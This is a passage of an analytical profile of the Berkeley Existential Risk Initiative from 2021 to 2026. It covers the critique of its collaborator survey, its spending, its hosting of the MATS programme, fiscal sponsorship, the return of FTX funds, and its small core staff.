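| April 2021 | 20 June | Over $2 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge |
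| May 2022 | 26 June | Over $4 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT |
| July 2023 | 31 August | Over $6 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT |

BERI took about three years to provide its first $1 million of support and about one year to provide the next. From 2021 it added "elsewhere" or "more" to the list of universities in its calls, so Cambridge's absence from the later lists does not mean BERI had stopped working there.

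BERI's work at Stanford included paying students or other junior researchers to spend a summer researching existential risk. In May 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for BERI to provide stipends for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's summer research fellowship. Running such a programme mostly involves making many modest payments on time, which BERI is better suited to do than a committee of grantmakers.

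BERI also reached universities not known for work on existential risk, such as Teesside University in north-east England. The university's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund* records a project on existential risks from AI that ran from January to December 2021. By January 2022 BERI counted 14 university collaborations, and Bernath was running the organization from New York.

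## 2022 to 2026: survey results, growth and fiscal sponsorship

### The January 2022 survey

In January 2022 BERI asked 58 people, at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, what difference its help had made. It favoured people it had helped recently, including 47 it had helped in 2021, and added some it had worked with closely before then. The survey was anonymous, and 28 people replied, just under half.

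In 2017 BERI had planned to ask researchers how many hours it saved them. It now asked what would have happened to their projects without it, which is closer to what a donor needs to know. On average, respondents thought that 35% of the projects BERI helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or with more of the researchers' own time and effort. BERI made little or no difference to the remaining 11% or so. They also thought that BERI had made 1% of projects slower or more difficult.

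Only 23 people answered the question behind that last figure. Twenty-two said zero and one said 20%, for an average of 0.87%, which rounds to 1%. The one person who said 20% may have had a bad experience with one project in five. If the five people who skipped the question had also said 20%, the average would have been a little over 4%. That would still mean few projects suffered, but the 1% figure looks more precise than the data allow.

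The percentages are also averages over people, although BERI presented them as shares of projects. If one researcher has ten projects and says that 10% of them depended on BERI, and another has one project and says 100%, their answers average 55%, but only two of the eleven projects, or 18%, depended on BERI. BERI acknowledged in a footnote that its method assumed every collaborator had the same number of projects, which was not the case.

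BERI's choice of whom to survey probably made the results more favorable, because people who had used its services often were more likely to be on the list than people who had tried them once and lost interest. The 30 people who did not reply may also have had less favorable views of BERI. If all of them had answered that none of their projects depended on it, the 35% would fall to about 17%. That assumption is deliberately harsh, but 17% would still be a good result for a service whose main purpose is to save time.

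A comparison group would have improved the survey more than a higher response rate. BERI could have asked the applicants it turned down for its 2021 collaborations whether their projects went ahead anyway. Instead, the survey relies on researchers' guesses about what they would have done without BERI's help, which was free and which they presumably wanted to keep.

The written comments were mostly positive. Respondents praised BERI's speed and flexibility, and one doubted they could have set up their organisation without it. BERI published four answers about what people disliked. One respondent could think of nothing, another wished there were more of BERI, and a third said that BERI's advice was about 90% good but that it would sometimes have been better to follow their own intuition.

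The fourth respondent's work no longer qualified for BERI's support after they left a research group. They had to move their operations to another organisation and would have liked BERI to help for longer. This was a limit of BERI's model, which tied support to membership of a university group.

BERI also used the survey for recruitment. In the May 2022 call for collaborators, sawyer directed applicants to the results.

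### From 14 collaborations to more than 115

BERI's published counts rose steeply after the survey, but they do not all count the same thing.

| Date | BERI's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 14 | University collaborations |
| Early 2024 | 37 | University groups it was then working with |
| April 2026 | Over 115 | "Active collaborations" in 15 countries |
| 2026 | Over 150 | Groups and projects supported since 2017 |

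In early 2024 BERI said it had taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any previous year. Many of these were probably trial collaborations, which were small. In its tax filing for 2023, BERI reported spending $2,262,810 on its main university collaborations and $220,664 on trial ones, which it described as more exploratory and more varied. Trials received about 9% of the money spent on collaborations. Open Philanthropy's $70,000 grant for the programme was meant to enlarge the 2024 cohort so that more groups could benefit.

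It is unclear whether the figure of 115 covers only active collaborations. BERI described them as active in an EA Forum post in April 2026, but wrote on its home page that it had "supported over 115 research groups and projects", which could include some that had ended. The same page also gave a total of more than 150. The figures are consistent if 150 is the number since 2017 and 115 the number still running. By then BERI was counting fellowship programmes and policy initiatives as well as university groups, so the increase does not show that its university work had tripled since early 2024.

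BERI's spending grew more slowly. It roughly tripled in three years, from $2.4 million in 2021 to $7.0 million in 2023 and $7.6 million in 2024. The 2024 figure comes from Siviq, a website that publishes data from charities' tax returns. That year, spending exceeded income by $1.8 million, and BERI's net assets fell to $4.3 million. Such a deficit need not mean trouble, because charities often receive a large gift in one year and spend it in the next.

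In the April 2026 post, BERI also reported exceeding $8.26 million "in grants in 2025" but did not specify whether it had received or paid them. It had probably received them, because Impala, a service for grant seekers, puts the grants BERI paid in 2024 at nearly $2.1 million, and paying $8.26 million would have meant a fourfold rise in one year. As income, $8.26 million would be about the same as BERI's total for 2017, when most of the money came from Tallinn for BERI to give away.

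BERI's home page also reports more than $33 million in programme spending since 2017. This is plausible, as its tax filings show total spending of $31.2 million by the end of 2024. But the $33 million includes the grants of 2018 and 2019, so it is not comparable to the $6 million that *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* reports for support to university groups.

### The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme

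BERI's spending doubled between 2022 and 2023, and much of the 2023 total went to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS). MATS matched new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, interpretability and governance. For ten weeks the scholars did research and attended talks and workshops with other AI safety researchers in Berkeley.

MATS cost $3,722,621 in 2023, according to BERI's filing. That was more than half of everything BERI spent that year and one and a half times what it spent on all its university collaborations together. The programme's co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, were on BERI's payroll, and each earned slightly more than Bernath, who ran BERI. BERI spent $1.6 million on travel across all its work. MATS would explain a large part of that, because it brings scholars to one city and houses them.

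The programme's earlier name, SERI MATS, refers to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group that BERI already supported. But by late 2023 it was a large programme with its own leaders, more like an independent charity than a laboratory that needed help with tasks such as web development.

In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $345,000 for the MATS programme and $97,000 for its London branch, both to be paid to BERI. In 2024 it recommended $639,000 to MATS Research, Inc., the programme's own charity. BERI had employed the programme's staff and handled its money while MATS grew large enough to do both itself.

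This is among the better evidence that BERI could manage more than small purchases. It does not show that MATS needed BERI in particular, since other charities offered similar hosting. BERI's later growth is also more impressive because its spending rose again in 2024 while its largest project was leaving. Some of that spending may have been money that went to MATS when it left, which would fit the rise in BERI's grants from $847,312 in 2023 to the nearly $2.1 million that Impala lists for 2024.

 

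### Fiscal sponsorship in practice

By 2026 BERI described its two main kinds of work as university collaborations and fiscally sponsored projects. The change is visible in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations, which shows both the project the assessors chose and the charity that receives the money.

In the first half of 2021, every project on the list with BERI as its receiving charity belonged to a university. The projects were FHI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (both then at Oxford), the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their recommendations totaled about $1.15 million. The 2026 list includes projects outside universities as well.

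| Project paid through BERI, 2026 | Recommended | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $1,395,000 | $206,000 |
| BERI itself | $549,000 | None |
| GreenEarth | $378,000 | $82,000 |
| Existential Risk Laboratory, University of Chicago | $329,000 | None |
| Conflict Superintelligence Institute | $186,000 | $39,000 |
| ILINA Program | $121,000 | $459,000 |
| BERI's collaboration with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | $57,000 | None |
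| Total | $3,015,000 | $786,000 |

A project receives its matching pledge only if it raises money elsewhere. This matters most to the ILINA Program, whose pledge is almost four times its firm recommendation.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not label each legal arrangement, so its list is not enough to determine which projects BERI sponsors. The Chicago laboratory is part of a university and is probably a collaboration. Its money went to the university in 2023 and to BERI by 2026. The Oxford China Policy Lab looks more like a sponsored project. It first appeared on the list in late 2022 with $10,000, and its money has always gone through BERI. In contrast, a 2025 recommendation for another Oxford group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, went to a University of Oxford trust.

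Sponsorship removes the limit the survey respondent ran into, since a project can keep BERI's help without belonging to a university. BERI also takes on more responsibility, because a sponsored project has no university to rely on.

Recommendations through BERI came to $411,000 in 2024 and $990,000 in 2025, before matching pledges. The rise to $3,015,000 in 2026 was largely due to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who had not appeared on the list before and accounted for about $2,065,000. Tallinn's share was $950,000, slightly less than the year before.

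Most of this money was for the projects, and BERI's own share was $549,000, or 18%. General support for BERI had been $126,000 in 2024 and zero in 2025. At the end of 2023, donors had also restricted $5.4 million of BERI's $6.1 million in reserves to particular purposes, leaving $697,155 that BERI could spend as it chose.

### Returning the FTX money

BERI's small free reserve left it less able to absorb an unexpected bill. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy estate tried to recover money that FTX had given away. BERI had received $100,000 from FTX's Future Fund by July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry.

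BERI later announced the outcome of settlement proceedings for returning its FTX funds, and shared the news on the EA Forum because other recipients might face similar claims. The post did not state the sum or the terms. The most likely figure is the $389,745 that BERI recorded as "return of grant funds" in its tax filing for 2023. However, the filing does not name FTX, and the sum is nearly four times the known FTX grant. FTX may have given more after July 2022, or BERI may have returned another funder's money in the same year.

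If BERI paid the whole sum to the FTX estate, the payment equalled more than half of its unrestricted reserve at the end of that year. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also had an FTX grant, explained in *Funding from FTX* that returning its grant was an easy decision because it had spent little of the money and had other willing donors. It returned the grant after deducting legal and administrative costs. Whether BERI could make the same deduction is unknown.

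### A core staff of one, then two

BERI reported 30 employees for 2023, but nearly all of them worked inside the groups and programmes it supported. Bernath ran the organisation alone until Elizabeth Cooper became deputy director around April 2023.

Cooper described the job in October 2024, using a year of BERI's time records. Direct support for university collaborations took 35% of the time, general management 23%, finance 15%, external communications 8% and professional development 5%. The remaining 14% included personnel matters and fundraising.

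In a 40-hour week, 35% is 14 hours, or about 23 minutes for each of the 37 groups if divided equally, in addition to whatever Bernath provided. Many groups probably needed nothing in most weeks, and the larger ones had BERI employees of their own. Even so, with only two people, illness, departures or a sudden rise in requests would have been hard to cope with.

Bernath stopped being director in 2024, and by March 2025 Cause IQ, a charity data service, listed an executive director named Elizabeth, evidently Cooper. Cause IQ also showed BERI's California charity registration as delinquent on 5 March 2025, a status that bars a charity from operating or raising money in the state. Late paperwork often causes this status, which can be corrected, but the lapse is awkward for an organisation that handles compliance for others.

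### Goals without a published result

BERI ended its annual reports for 2020 and 2021 with predictions about the following year. To be more transparent and accountable, it added a list of goals in early 2024. Goals are a stricter test of a charity's performance, because a prediction can be correct even if the charity does badly.

The natural place to report the results was an annual report for 2024. But when BERI updated the donor list on its Transparency page in July 2025, the latest annual report and audited accounts there were for 2023. That left 2024, the first year for which BERI set public goals, as the first year since 2020 without a report on the page.

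BERI also published no blog posts for nearly two years, until in April 2026 it announced "Coming Up for Air", a post about its past, present and plans. The title and timing suggest that its small staff had prioritized collaborators' requests over writing about them. That choice is defensible in any one month, but it left donors with little besides tax filings to judge how BERI had handled a period of rapid change.

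BERI was advertising two jobs at the time, one of them as an assistant to the Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour. The initial six months would cost roughly $9,000 to $13,000, and any extension depended on raising more money. BERI had given CHAI the same kind of help in 2017.

The other was for a deputy director who would eventually run BERI. BERI had last searched for a deputy less than two years earlier. It said that five or six people would do this work at a larger organisation, and offered $110,000 to $150,000 a year.
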